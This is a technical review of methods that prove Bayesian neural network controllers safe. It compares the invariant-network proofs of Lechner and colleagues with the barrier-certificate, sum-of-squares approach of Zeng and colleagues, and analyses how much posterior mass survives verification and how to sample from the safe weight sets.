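A box with a radius of two standard deviations contains much less than 95% of the posterior, because every weight has to fall within its interval at once. The standard deviations are also small. According to the notes that Lechner and colleagues published with their code, they are 0.1 in the networks with random weights from the second layer on and 0.05 in the others. A verified radius of 2 in the first group therefore lets each random weight vary by 0.2 either side of its mean. The radius of 0.5 for the linear system with random weights in all layers allows only 0.025.

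All the random weights in a network have the same standard deviation, which suggests that Lechner and colleagues fixed it in advance instead of learning it from data. In a fully trained posterior, some weights would vary much more than others, so a box with the same ε for every weight would fit it less well.

The running times are for Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a virtual machine with four processor cores. According to the notes, freely available solvers could handle only the linear system.

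### Exploring safely during training

Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to discover better behavior. Lechner and colleagues propose a training loop that gets this randomness by drawing weights inside a safe box around the current means. The loop starts from a safe controller, and after each update it moves any mean that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

The new mean network lies in the old box, so it is safe without a new proof. Some room for exploration may also remain. For example, if ε was 0.2 and no mean moved by more than 0.05, the box of radius 0.15 around the new means lies entirely within the old one. But if some mean has reached the edge of the old box, any further exploration requires a new proof.

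The paper's main text only sketches this extension, and the supplement adds pseudocode. Neither the paper nor Lechner's thesis tests it. Running time could be a serious obstacle. If each search took as long as the bootstrapped searches for the pendulum, 1,000 updates would take 11 hours with random weights from the second layer on and 10 days with random weights in all layers. Starting each search from the previous invariant would presumably shorten it.

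A more basic objection is that the proof requires exact equations for the plant. Anyone who has these can explore in simulation, where crashes do no harm. Safe exploration on the real plant is then worthwhile mainly when something other than its motion is unknown, such as a reward that depends on how comfortable passengers find the ride.

Anisimov and colleagues tested a related idea, with a box that stays fixed around the original weights. In one experiment, a controller learned to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares, without falling into holes, and then learned a new layout. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of runs on the old layout were still safe. A standard method that penalises changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and keeping the weights in a certified box raised it to 100%. The controller mastered the new layout with all three methods.

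The experiment shows that a certified box can leave enough room for learning, at least on a small grid. The guarantee covered only the old layout, and the controller could fall into holes while learning the new one, so the experiment did not test safe exploration. The guarantee also assumes that the controller always takes the action it rates highest, which rules out random exploration.

### Nonlinear, noisy and larger systems

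The induction proof works for any plant, but all the experiments use piecewise-linear ones. Nonlinear solvers such as dReal could in principle handle others, though more slowly. The pendulum model replaces the sine in the gravity term with straight lines, which makes gravity about a third too weak near upright. In this model, the motor can hold the rod still at any angle up to the unsafe limit of 0.9 radians. With the true sine, it cannot hold the rod beyond about 0.69 radians (40 degrees), so the proof does not apply to a real pendulum. Enclosing the sine between two sets of straight lines, and requiring the invariant to hold for any gravity between them, would have fixed this while keeping the problem piecewise linear. Zeng and colleagues handle the sine directly, in continuous time.

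When the search for an invariant runs out of time, the published algorithm returns "unsafe", though "unknown" would be more accurate. The system may be safe but need an invariant too complicated for 12 hidden units to represent, or the solver may have been too slow. In the collision avoidance tests, the search failed without bootstrapping on controllers of the same design as those it proved safe with bootstrapping.

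Proving that a weight box is unsafe requires a trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one. The counterexamples could supply the steps of such a trajectory, but the algorithm does not try to join them up, and Lechner and colleagues leave refutation to future work. Some later methods can show that a system is unsafe, though not for a given weight box:

- *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) derives upper bounds on the probability that a system with an ordinary neural network controller stays safe forever. A bound below 1 proves that some runs fail.
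- Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, enclose the set of all states from which some sequence of permitted actions keeps the plant within its limits forever. If an initial state lies outside this enclosure, no controller can be safe from there, whatever its weights.

The method also assumes a noise-free plant. Allowing a bounded disturbance would take a modest change, since the solver could treat the disturbance as one more unknown when it searches for a step that leaves the set. Akinwande and colleagues already allow such disturbances, but only for a fixed network and a limited number of steps. Gaussian noise is harder because it can usually push the state out of any bounded set, so the most one can prove is a probability of safety. Lechner's thesis suggests future work on this case using certificates based on a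 function of the state whose expected value falls over time.

Finally, the controllers are very small, with 16 hidden units and two or three state variables. Lechner and colleagues suggest taking the solver's task into account during training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) does something similar for ordinary networks, training a controller so that fast linear bounds are enough to find an invariant set. In one example, the region computed for step 23 lay entirely within the region for step 22, which proved that the system could never leave the step 22 region. For a BNN, the bounds would have to cover a box of weights as well as a set of states, which would make them looser.

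## How can a continuous-time nonlinear system be proved safe for all time?

Zeng and colleagues handle the plant and the random weights separately. They first compute how far the network's action can differ from a simple reference controller's while keeping the plant safe. Then they look for weights that keep the difference within that margin.

A safe control set connects the two phases. It assigns each state a range of actions, and any continuous controller that stays within these ranges keeps the system safe. The control envelope of Teuber and colleagues serves the same purpose for ordinary networks, but an engineer has to write it and prove it safe. Zeng and colleagues compute their ranges automatically from the trained network.

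### A margin around a polynomial

The reference controller starts as the network with every weight set to its posterior mean. The optimisation method that finds the barrier certificate needs polynomials, so Zeng and colleagues replace this network with a polynomial p(x). They simulate the closed loop under the network, record the states it visits, and choose the coefficients of p that minimise the average squared difference between p and the network at those states. A polynomial of degree 2 in seven variables has 36 coefficients.

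A poor fit cannot make the proof wrong, because the second phase compares the BNN's networks with p directly, but it does use up part of the margin. For example, the least-squares quadratic fit to a single ReLU between −1 and 1 is off by 0.094 at zero, and three of the six nonlinear test systems have a margin of only 0.1.

The safe control set is the band of actions from p(x) − γ to p(x) + γ. Every action in the band equals p(x) + e for some e between −γ and γ. A wider band leaves room for more weights, so Zeng and colleagues search for the largest γ for which a single barrier certificate B covers every action in the band. As before, B must be at least zero on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set. The third barrier condition becomes

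∇B(x) · f(x, p(x) + e) > 0 for every x in the domain with B(x) = 0 and every e between −γ and γ.

B is then increasing whenever it is zero, whichever of these actions the plant receives. The shared certificate B therefore allows the deviation e to change over time in any way. A BNN needs this freedom because its action in a given state changes with its weights. The definition of a safe control set does not provide this freedom because it covers only controllers that always take the same action in a given state.

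Consider again the plant dx/dt = x³ + u, with runs that start at |x| ≤ 0.5 and an unsafe set of 1.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.2. Let p(x) = −2x and B = 1 − x². With the action −2x + e, the rate of change of B is

−2x(x³ − 2x + e) = 4x² − 2x⁴ − 2xe

B is zero at x = 1, where the rate is 2 − 2e, and at x = −1, where the rate is 2 + 2e. Both rates are positive for every e in the band exactly when γ is below 1.

A different barrier, B = 2/3 − x², which is zero at |x| ≈ 0.82, gives a slightly wider band and works for any γ below 1.09. No barrier can do better, because a constant extra push of more than 1.09 carries the state from 0.5 to the unsafe set.

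### Replacing inequalities with sums of squares

The three conditions require certain polynomials to be positive or negative throughout a region. Deciding this exactly is very hard when there are many variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation replaces each condition with a stricter one that a computer can check much faster.

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals h₁² + … + hₖ² for some polynomials h₁, …, hₖ. Such a polynomial is never negative. However, some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

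Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, explain how a computer can write a polynomial as a sum of squares. It puts the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree into a vector m and looks for a symmetric matrix W such that the polynomial equals mᵀWm. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such W is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀWz is at least zero for every real vector z. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, can search for this W efficiently.

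The barrier conditions apply only in certain regions, so the regions have to enter the formulas too. Suppose that the initial set consists of the states where all the polynomials qⱼ are at least zero, and that polynomials hⱼ and gⱼ describe the domain and the unsafe set in the same way. Zeng and colleagues require each of these three expressions to be a sum of squares:

B − Σ σⱼqⱼ

∇B · f(x, p + e) − λB − Σ ρⱼhⱼ − ξ(γ² − e²) − ε₁

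−B − Σ κⱼgⱼ − ε₂

The multipliers σⱼ, ρⱼ, κⱼ and ξ are sums of squares, λ is any polynomial in x, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants.

The middle expression implies the third barrier condition. At any state in the domain where B is zero, and for any e in the band, the term λB is zero and neither ρⱼhⱼ nor ξ(γ² − e²) is negative. Since the whole expression is at least zero, the rate of change of B must be at least ε₁. The same argument applies to the other two expressions.

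For the one-dimensional plant with B = 1 − x², the multipliers λ = 2x² − 1, ξ = 1 and ρⱼ = 0 reduce the middle expression, before subtracting ε₁, to

(x − e)² + 1 − γ²

This is a sum of squares for any γ up to 1, and a γ below 1 allows a positive ε₁. With m = (1, x, e), the matrix W has rows (1 − γ², 0, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Replacing the inequalities with sums of squares therefore does not reduce the margin in this example.

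### Why the search for the margin is hard

Semidefinite programming requires the unknown coefficients to enter the conditions linearly. These conditions are instead bilinear matrix inequalities, because λB multiplies the unknown coefficients of λ by those of B, and ξ(γ² − e²) multiplies the coefficients of ξ by γ².

Products of unknowns can make the set of solutions non-convex, meaning the average of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, the pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both satisfy ab ≤ 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), does not. A solver that improves its answer step by step may therefore stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Even finding a solution is NP-hard in general.

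Zeng and colleagues use PENBMI, a solver for bilinear problems. Apart from numerical error, any γ it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. The true maximum may require a B of higher degree, or the relevant polynomial may be positive without having the required form. Higher-degree multipliers can help in the second case. Mihai Putinar proved that a polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitably bounded region always has such a form, but Ren and Zhao note that the required degree can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

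They also tested PENBMI on 1,000 polynomial systems without controllers, which they generated by choosing B first and then constructing dynamics for which it is a certificate. With a limit of one hour per system, PENBMI solved 36.4% of them. It solved 54.8% of the systems with two variables and 27.2% of those with five. All the multipliers had degree 2, so that limit, rather than the solver, may have caused some of the failures.

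Ren and Zhao avoid the bilinear problem by training a small language model to predict B. Once B is fixed, the remaining unknowns enter linearly, so an ordinary semidefinite solver can check the prediction. This solved 61.0% of the systems and took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 24.5 seconds for PENBMI. The test systems came from the same generator as the training examples, so these results probably overstate how well the model would do on other systems. The same approach could help with Zeng and colleagues' search for γ, because their conditions also become linear when both B and γ are fixed. One could predict B and then raise γ until the check fails.

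### Finding weights that stay within the margin

In the second phase, Zeng and colleagues draw up to 5,000 weight vectors from the posterior. Around each one, they build a weight box with sides proportional to each weight's spread. They keep the box if every network in it stays within γ of p at every state in the domain.

The check divides the domain into cells and, at the centre of each cell, computes D, the largest difference between p and the action of any network in the box. For a network with one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives D exactly, because the state is fixed at the centre and each weight appears only once in the calculation.

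Elsewhere in the cell, the difference may be larger. Let L be an upper bound on how steeply any network in the box can vary within the cell, plus the same bound for p. Moving a distance r from the centre can then increase the difference by at most Lr. With n state variables and cells whose sides have length 2δ, the corners are √n · δ from the centre. The box therefore passes if every cell satisfies

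D + L√n · δ ≤ γ

If any cell fails, the algorithm discards the whole box and moves on to the next draw. The discarded box may still be safe, since it might have passed with smaller cells.

The union of all the kept boxes is a safe weight set, because weights from any of them keep the action in the band around p, and B covers the whole band. The weights can even move between boxes during a run, which might not be safe if each box had its own certificate.

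Because the boxes share a certificate, the safe weight set can also grow one box at a time. A kept box stays valid regardless of later ones, and together the boxes can form a shape that no single box could. Lechner and colleagues must prove a new invariant each time they enlarge their box.

### What each step loses

The method rejects some weights that are safe. To see how many, let the controller in the one-dimensional example be u = −wx, where w has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Let the domain be |x| ≤ 1.2.

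| Requirement | Weights accepted | Draws rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe from \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | w at least 0.25 | 6 in a million |
| B = 1 − x² is a barrier certificate | w above 1 | 0.6% |
| The action is within 1 of −2x throughout the domain | 1.17 to 2.83 | 4% |
| One box centred on the mean passes the check with ten cells | 1.57 to 2.43 | 28% |

The closed loop is dx/dt = x(x² − w). If w is at least 0.25, the state cannot move outwards from |x| = 0.5, so every run is safe. The certificate B = 1 − x² requires a larger w because it places the barrier at |x| = 1, where the plant pushes outwards more strongly. A barrier just outside the initial set would accept almost every safe weight, but it would allow a band of only about 0.875. Maximising γ therefore does not necessarily maximise the set of weights that the barrier itself could accept.

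The third requirement uses the band. The network differs from p by |w − 2| · |x|, which is largest at the edge of the domain. For γ just below 1, the limit is |w − 2| < 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The better barrier at |x| ≈ 0.82 raises this limit to 0.91. Weights above 2.83 are rejected only because the band is symmetric. A network with w = 5 pushes the state towards zero harder than p does, which is harmless here.

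Checking the band only at the states where B is zero would be enough, since the third barrier condition applies nowhere else. In the example, this would raise the limit on |w − 2| from 0.83 to 1. With more variables, it would also leave far fewer cells to check, because the states where B is zero form a surface rather than a solid region. Using different lower and upper margins would also allow the weights above 3.

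The largest loss comes from the check with ten cells. For a box from 2 − r to 2 + r, the networks' slope is at most 2 + r and the slope of p is 2, so L = 4 + r. The condition at the outermost cell becomes 1.2r + 4δ ≤ 1. No box passes with four cells, but r can be up to 0.03 with five cells, 0.43 with ten, and 0.79 with a hundred.

L is so large because it adds the slopes of the network and p, although both slope in the same direction. Their difference, (2 − w)x, has a slope of at most r. A method that bounded the difference as a single function could avoid most of this loss. The linear bounds of Wicker and colleagues, for example, retain information about how the network's output depends on the state.

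### Results on six nonlinear systems

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables. Each BNN has one hidden layer of 16 ReLUs, so it has 65 to 145 random weights and offsets. The barrier certificates have degree 2, except for one of degree 4, and all the reference polynomials have degree 2.

| System | State variables | Margin γ | Radius of box around the mean, in standard deviations | Posterior mass of that box | Posterior mass of all kept boxes |
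|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | 2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Academic 3D | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Chesi 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| LALO20, a model of oscillations in cells | 7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

A controller restricted to the kept boxes would therefore discard at most one draw in 20. For most of the systems, combining boxes covers much more of the posterior than a single box does. For Dubins' car, the box around the mean contains 54% of the posterior, while all the kept boxes together contain 96%.

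All six figures for the box around the mean agree with the formula for independent Gaussian weights. For Dubins' car, each weight has a 99.07% chance of falling within 2.6 standard deviations of its mean, so the chance that all 65 weights do is 0.9907^65, or about 0.54.

The totals in the last column are harder to confirm. Zeng and colleagues describe the boxes as small, but small boxes contain almost none of a distribution over 145 weights. Even if all 5,000 draws for LALO20 gave a kept box and no boxes overlapped, each box would have to extend about 2.7 standard deviations on either side of its centre for the total to reach 0.95. Boxes that wide do overlap, so the real ones must be wider still. Subtracting the overlaps exactly in 145 dimensions also takes a great deal of computation. The totals could be tested simply by drawing fresh weight vectors and counting how many land in a kept box,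 but the paper reports neither such a test nor any running times.

### Plants that are not polynomial

The sum-of-squares conditions require polynomial dynamics, but many plants have non-polynomial dynamics. The pendulum's gravity term, for example, contains a sine. Zeng and colleagues propose enclosing such terms with Taylor models. For |θ| ≤ 0.9, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ to within 0.005. One can add the error to the conditions as another unknown with its own fixed range and treat it like e, so that the proof covers the true pendulum.

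The enclosure becomes less accurate over a wider range. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) includes a test problem with Dubins' car, which drives at constant speed and steers towards a straight line. The car's distance from the line changes at a rate of sin θ, where θ is its angle to the line, and the domain allows angles of up to 126 degrees. At that angle, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by 0.38. Adding the next term, θ⁵/120, reduces the error to 0.05 but raises the degree of the whole problem. The paper does not state which polynomial was used for the car or whether the proof allows for its error. If it does not, the result holds only for an approximate model of the car.

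Another option is polynomial lifting, which *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) applies to robots. In general, lifting adds variables to make the dynamics polynomial. For the pendulum, one can add s = sin θ and c = cos θ, which change at the rates cv and −sv and always satisfy s² + c² = 1. This substitution is exact, but it gives the problem more variables.

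The method as presented also assumes that the controller has a single output. In principle, it is straightforward to extend to several outputs. Each output gets its own reference polynomial and its own deviation e, and the third condition must hold for every combination of deviations. A drone with four motors would need four deviations.

### How the work grows with the number of variables

The number of variables affects the two phases very differently. If the third condition has degree 4, the matrix W has 10 rows with two state variables and one deviation, 45 with seven state variables and one deviation, and 78 with seven state variables and four deviations. For a fixed degree, the number of rows grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the bilinear search can still fail.

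The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a system has seven variables, γ = 0.1 and L = 1, and the networks match p perfectly at the centre of every cell. Then δ can be at most 0.1/√7, about 0.038. If each side of the domain has length 1, this requires 14 divisions per variable and more than 100 million cells for each box. If L were 0.1, two divisions per variable and 128 cells would be enough.

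The method is therefore practical in seven dimensions only if the controller is fairly flat or the domain is small. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the state space makes the second phase slow, and leave how to divide it well to future work. Varying the cell size would be an obvious improvement, since only regions where the network is steep or close to the edge of the band need small cells.

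### Numerical errors in the proof

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so their solutions satisfy the conditions only approximately. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) points out that a bound reported by such a solver may therefore be invalid. *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) states that some problems have no solution in rational numbers. For these problems, a solver that works with rational numbers can only approximate a solution.

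If the solver returned −1.0000001 instead of −1 in the matrix W from the one-dimensional example, the term (x − e)² would become slightly negative wherever x = e, and the polynomial would no longer be a sum of squares. With γ = 0.9, the error would be harmless because the constant 1 − γ² = 0.19 far outweighs it throughout the domain, but with γ = 1 the constant is zero and cannot offset the error. Maximising γ pushes the solution towards this limit, so a careful engineer would choose a γ slightly below the maximum. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ also leave some room for error, but whether they leave enough depends on the solver's accuracy.

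Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example in which a numerical solver's result is badly wrong. For a short program that repeatedly replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then x₂ with −x₁, the solver gave no warning and returned a polynomial that was supposed to stay positive from one step to the next. The polynomial is about 3.5 at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, but one step later, at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = −10, it is about −24,000.

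Zeng and colleagues do not describe an exact check of their certificates, so their results are numerical evidence that falls just short of a proof. A method from Henrion and colleagues can supply the missing check. It rounds the solver's output to fractions, compensates for the remaining error with a constant, and adjusts the solution to absorb that constant, which gives a certificate that anyone can verify with exact arithmetic. The method needs linear conditions, and the barrier conditions become linear once λ and γ are fixed at the values that PENBMI found. The range check in the second phase also uses floating-point arithmetic, but rounding every bound outwards would be enough to make it rigorous.

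### Later work

No later paper appears to address the same problem of guaranteeing safety for all time when a BNN controls a continuous-time plant. Several members of the group have instead continued with ordinary networks. In *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) let a learner propose the barrier certificate and use sums of squares only to verify it, which avoids the bilinear search.

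In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (2025), Zhao, Ren and colleagues also change the controller when the proof fails. They enclose the trained network between polynomials, much as the band around p does, and search for a barrier certificate. If the best candidate is not valid, they use it to penalise the controller in further training and try again. They report success on systems with up to 12 state variables. *An iterative scheme of hybrid controller synthesis for nonlinear systems* (2025) combines reinforcement learning, low-degree polynomials and barrier certificates to produce ordinary neural networks that are safe. A similar loop could presumably train a BNN whose posterior fits inside the band, but none of these papers attempts it.

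Other researchers have combined barrier certificates with Bayesian uncertainty about the plant. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) uses sums of squares for plants whose equations must be inferred from data.

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) is closer in structure to the safe weight set approach, but its guarantee is weaker. It takes a set of plant parameters with a posterior probability of at least 1 − η, and requires one barrier function to work for every parameter in the set. A BNN controller can redraw unsafe weights, which makes safety certain if the plant model is right. The plant's true parameters are fixed, and if they lie outside the set, the barrier function does not guarantee safety, so the plant is guaranteed safe only with probability 1 − η.

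## How much of the trained controller survives the proof?

After either proof, the controller may draw its weights only from the safe weight set. The posterior mass of that set is the usual measure of how much of the trained controller remains.

### The mass of one box

Suppose that a posterior has k independent Gaussian weights, and that a box around the means extends r standard deviations either way in each of them. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(r) is the probability that a Gaussian value lies less than r standard deviations above its mean. One weight falls inside its interval with probability Φ(r) − Φ(−r), which equals 2Φ(r) − 1 by symmetry. Because the weights are independent, these probabilities multiply:

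mass = (2Φ(r) − 1)ᵏ

The formula reproduces figures that Zeng and colleagues published. It gives 0.45 for r = 2 and k = 17, 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ for r = 0.5 and k = 97, and 0.58 for r = 2.9 and k = 145.

| Radius in standard deviations | 17 weights | 97 weights | 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁶ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.011 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

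With 97 weights, a draw from the posterior has, on average, four or five weights more than two standard deviations from their means, so a draw with none is rare. But the radius needs to grow only slightly to offset many more weights. Keeping 90% of the posterior takes a radius of 2.7 standard deviations for 17 weights, 3.3 for 97 and 5.3 for a million.

Much of the loss can come from the shape of the box rather than from unsafe weights. Suppose an output is the sum of 16 equally important random weights, and every action within three standard deviations of the mean action is acceptable. A draw then gives an acceptable action 99.7% of the time. But the box must also include the case where all 16 weights err in the same direction at once, so the largest box that passes has a radius of 0.75 standard deviations in each weight and a probability mass of 0.00006. If a single random weight produced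 the same spread of actions, the box would have a radius of 3 standard deviations and a mass of 99.7%.

### The mass of several boxes

If several boxes do not overlap, their masses simply add up, as Wicker and colleagues showed in 2020:

mass = Σᵢ Πⱼ [Φ(bᵢⱼ) − Φ(aᵢⱼ)]

Here aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the ends of box i in weight j, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

Adding the masses of overlapping boxes would count some weights twice. With a single weight, the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2 have masses of 0.68 and 0.48, which add up to more than 1. Subtracting the mass of their overlap, 0.34, gives the correct total of 0.82. In many dimensions, one can instead cut the overlap out of one of the boxes, but what remains is usually not a box. Dividing it into boxes can take two pieces per weight, or 194 for 97 weights, and each further overlap can multiply the number of pieces.

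In 2023, Wicker and colleagues proposed Bonferroni's inequalities as a correction that needs less computation. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so its mass is easy to compute. Subtracting the masses of all pairwise overlaps from the plain sum gives a lower bound on the mass of the union, and adding back the triple overlaps gives an upper bound. (The printed formula has its signs reversed.) The lower bound is poor when boxes overlap heavily. For example, for three identical boxes of mass 0.5, it is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

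An error in this total would misstate how much of the posterior remains, but every box would still be safe, so a statistical estimate is good enough. If the mass is near 0.95, 10,000 fresh draws from the posterior estimate it to within about half a percentage point.

### The two methods on the same problems

Zeng and colleagues applied their method to the three test problems of Lechner and colleagues and calculated the masses for both methods:

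| Problem | Random weights | Lechner: radius | Lechner: mass | Zeng: radius of central box | Zeng: mass of central box | Zeng: mass of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | From second layer | 2 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | All layers | 0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | From second layer | 2 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All layers | 1.5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
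| Collision avoidance | From second layer | 2 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | 1.5 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The newer method keeps more of the posterior in every row. The difference is greatest when all layers are random, where the older method keeps almost none of it.

The layer sizes that Lechner and colleagues list give 65 weights and offsets for the all-layer networks for the linear system and the pendulum, but the masses fit 97. The extra 32 equal the number of weights between the two inputs and the 16 hidden units, so the published networks may have separate weights for the positive and negative parts of each input. The difference matters little, because even with 65 weights and offsets, a box of radius 0.5 would have a mass of only 8 × 10⁻²⁸.

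The collision avoidance rows may not compare the two methods on the same controller. The older method's mass of 0.09 at radius 2 implies 51 random weights, which fits a network with three outputs, presumably one for each possible move. The newer method's mass of 0.99 at radius 3.4 implies about 17, which fits a network with one output; with 51 weights, the mass would be 0.97. In the all-layer row, the older method's mass implies 163 weights and the newer one's about 129. Zeng and colleagues assume a controller with a single output, so they may have verified only one output, or a different network, which could explain the lower counts.

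The plants also differ, because the older proofs are for discrete time, in which the controller holds each action for a whole step, while the newer ones assume it reacts continuously. The sum-of-squares conditions also need polynomial dynamics, and a limit on the motor's torque is not polynomial. The article does not explain how the comparison treats this limit, which matters because a stronger motor would make the pendulum easier to keep safe.

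The older method's coarse schedule of radii may explain some of the gaps. The schedule goes from 2 to 3, so the difference between 2.4 and 2 for the pendulum may not be real. The schedule cannot explain the gap for the all-layer linear system, where the next radius after 0.5 is 1, because even a box of radius 1 would have a mass of only 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The totals in the last column are again possible only with wide boxes, though the article does not state their width. For the all-layer linear system, a box that extends 2.3 standard deviations around a random draw has an average mass of 0.000024, so 5,000 such boxes would have a total mass of about 0.12, far below the reported 0.90. If the boxes extended 3 standard deviations, their average mass would be 0.035, and 5,000 of them could cover nearly the whole posterior if enough passed the check.

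It would be odd, though, for boxes that wide to pass verification around random draws when the box around the mean reaches only 2.3 standard deviations. The reported central box may just be the largest box centred on the mean that fits inside one of the others. The others would then have to extend at least about 4 standard deviations. At 4.5, a single one would hold 0.87 of the posterior on average, and a few together could easily reach 0.90.

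When the older method looks for larger weight sets, it reuses the previous invariant network and its labelled states, but not the proof. Zeng and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they also criticise it for being unable to reuse results for smaller sets.

### Drawing weights from the safe set

The rejection sampling that Lechner and colleagues propose takes an average of 1 divided by the mass draws per action. That is 2.2 draws at a mass of 0.45 and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ at a mass of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, which would take around 10²⁴ years at a billion draws per second.

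Redrawing only the weights that fall outside their intervals, as Lechner's thesis suggests, takes about 250 single-weight draws for the same box with 97 weights. This works because the restricted posterior is a product of independent distributions, one per weight, each a Gaussian truncated to that weight's interval.

Another exact method needs no redrawing. For each weight, the controller draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

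w = μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(−r) + U · (2Φ(r) − 1))

With r = 0.5 and U = 0.9, the expression inside Φ⁻¹ is 0.309 + 0.9 × 0.383 = 0.653, so the weight lies 0.39 standard deviations above its mean. The result has exactly the same distribution as with rejection sampling, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

For several boxes that do not overlap, the controller first picks a box with probability proportional to its mass and then draws a weight vector inside it. If the boxes overlap, this method oversamples weight vectors that lie in more than one. The controller can correct for this by accepting each draw with probability 1/n, where n is the number of boxes that contain it. When the total mass is 0.95, plain rejection is simpler and needs only 1.05 draws on average.

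Correlated weights are harder to handle, because truncating one weight's distribution changes the distribution of the others. If the posterior is stored as a list of samples, such as the output of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the controller can keep only the samples that lie in the safe set, though there may be none if the set is small.

The safe control set of Zeng and colleagues permits another approach, which neither paper tests. The controller could draw weights from the full posterior, compute the action, and redraw only if the action falls outside the band p(x) ± γ for the current state. The barrier certificate already covers every action in the band, so no safe weight set is needed. This approach would also keep weights whose actions leave the band only in states the plant never visits. But the controller would have to check the action at every step, and it may have to discard weights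 drawn for the whole run.

### What happens to the spread of actions

Sampling takes little compute, so the main drawback of a low mass is that the controller no longer follows the posterior it learned. Restricting a single draw to a set of mass M changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − M, so a high mass rules out a large change. When M is 0.95, the probability of any action or range of actions changes by at most five percentage points.

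A low mass does not necessarily mean that the actions change much. Cutting a Gaussian off at r standard deviations multiplies its standard deviation by

√(1 − 2rφ(r) / (2Φ(r) − 1))

where φ is the Gaussian density. This leaves 88% of the spread at r = 2, 74% at r = 1.5, 54% at r = 1 and 28% at r = 0.5. With 97 weights, a box of radius 2 has a mass of only 0.011, yet each weight keeps most of its spread.

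With few weights, the restriction can keep much of the posterior mass and still narrow the spread of actions considerably. In the two-weight pendulum example, a box of radius 1 keeps 47% of the posterior mass, but at θ = 0.3 it cuts the standard deviation of the action from 0.24 to 0.13. It would therefore be useful to report the spread of actions before and after the restriction alongside the mass, which neither paper does.

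If only the last layer is random and the box is centred on the means, the restriction leaves the mean action unchanged and shrinks the spread by the same factor in every state, at least before any motor limit applies, so the states where the network was most uncertain remain the most uncertain. A union of boxes can be asymmetric about the means, and may shift the mean action if, for example, it excludes mainly weak controllers.

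A smaller spread leaves less randomness for exploration. It also makes the spread less useful as a warning of unfamiliar states, but a controller can avoid this by computing the warning from the full posterior and restricting only the samples it uses to choose actions.

### Making fewer weights random

The mass of a box rises quickly as the number of random weights falls, which suggests making only part of the network Bayesian. Research on prediction tasks gives this some support. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) compared fully and partly random networks using four inference methods and eight data sets, and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with all layers random classified 77.7% of images correctly, while one with only its input layer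 random reached 79.5%, about the same as an ordinary network.

They also found that making more weights random could hurt performance on unfamiliar data. In tests on small regression problems, they held out the middle 10% of the data for testing. Performance first improved and then declined as the number of random weights grew, even with accurate sampling from the posterior.

None of these networks controlled a plant, and the choice of which layers are random matters. In Lechner and colleagues' controllers where only the last layer is random, the action in any given state is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian before any motor limit is applied. This single-peaked distribution cannot represent a choice between two good actions, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle.

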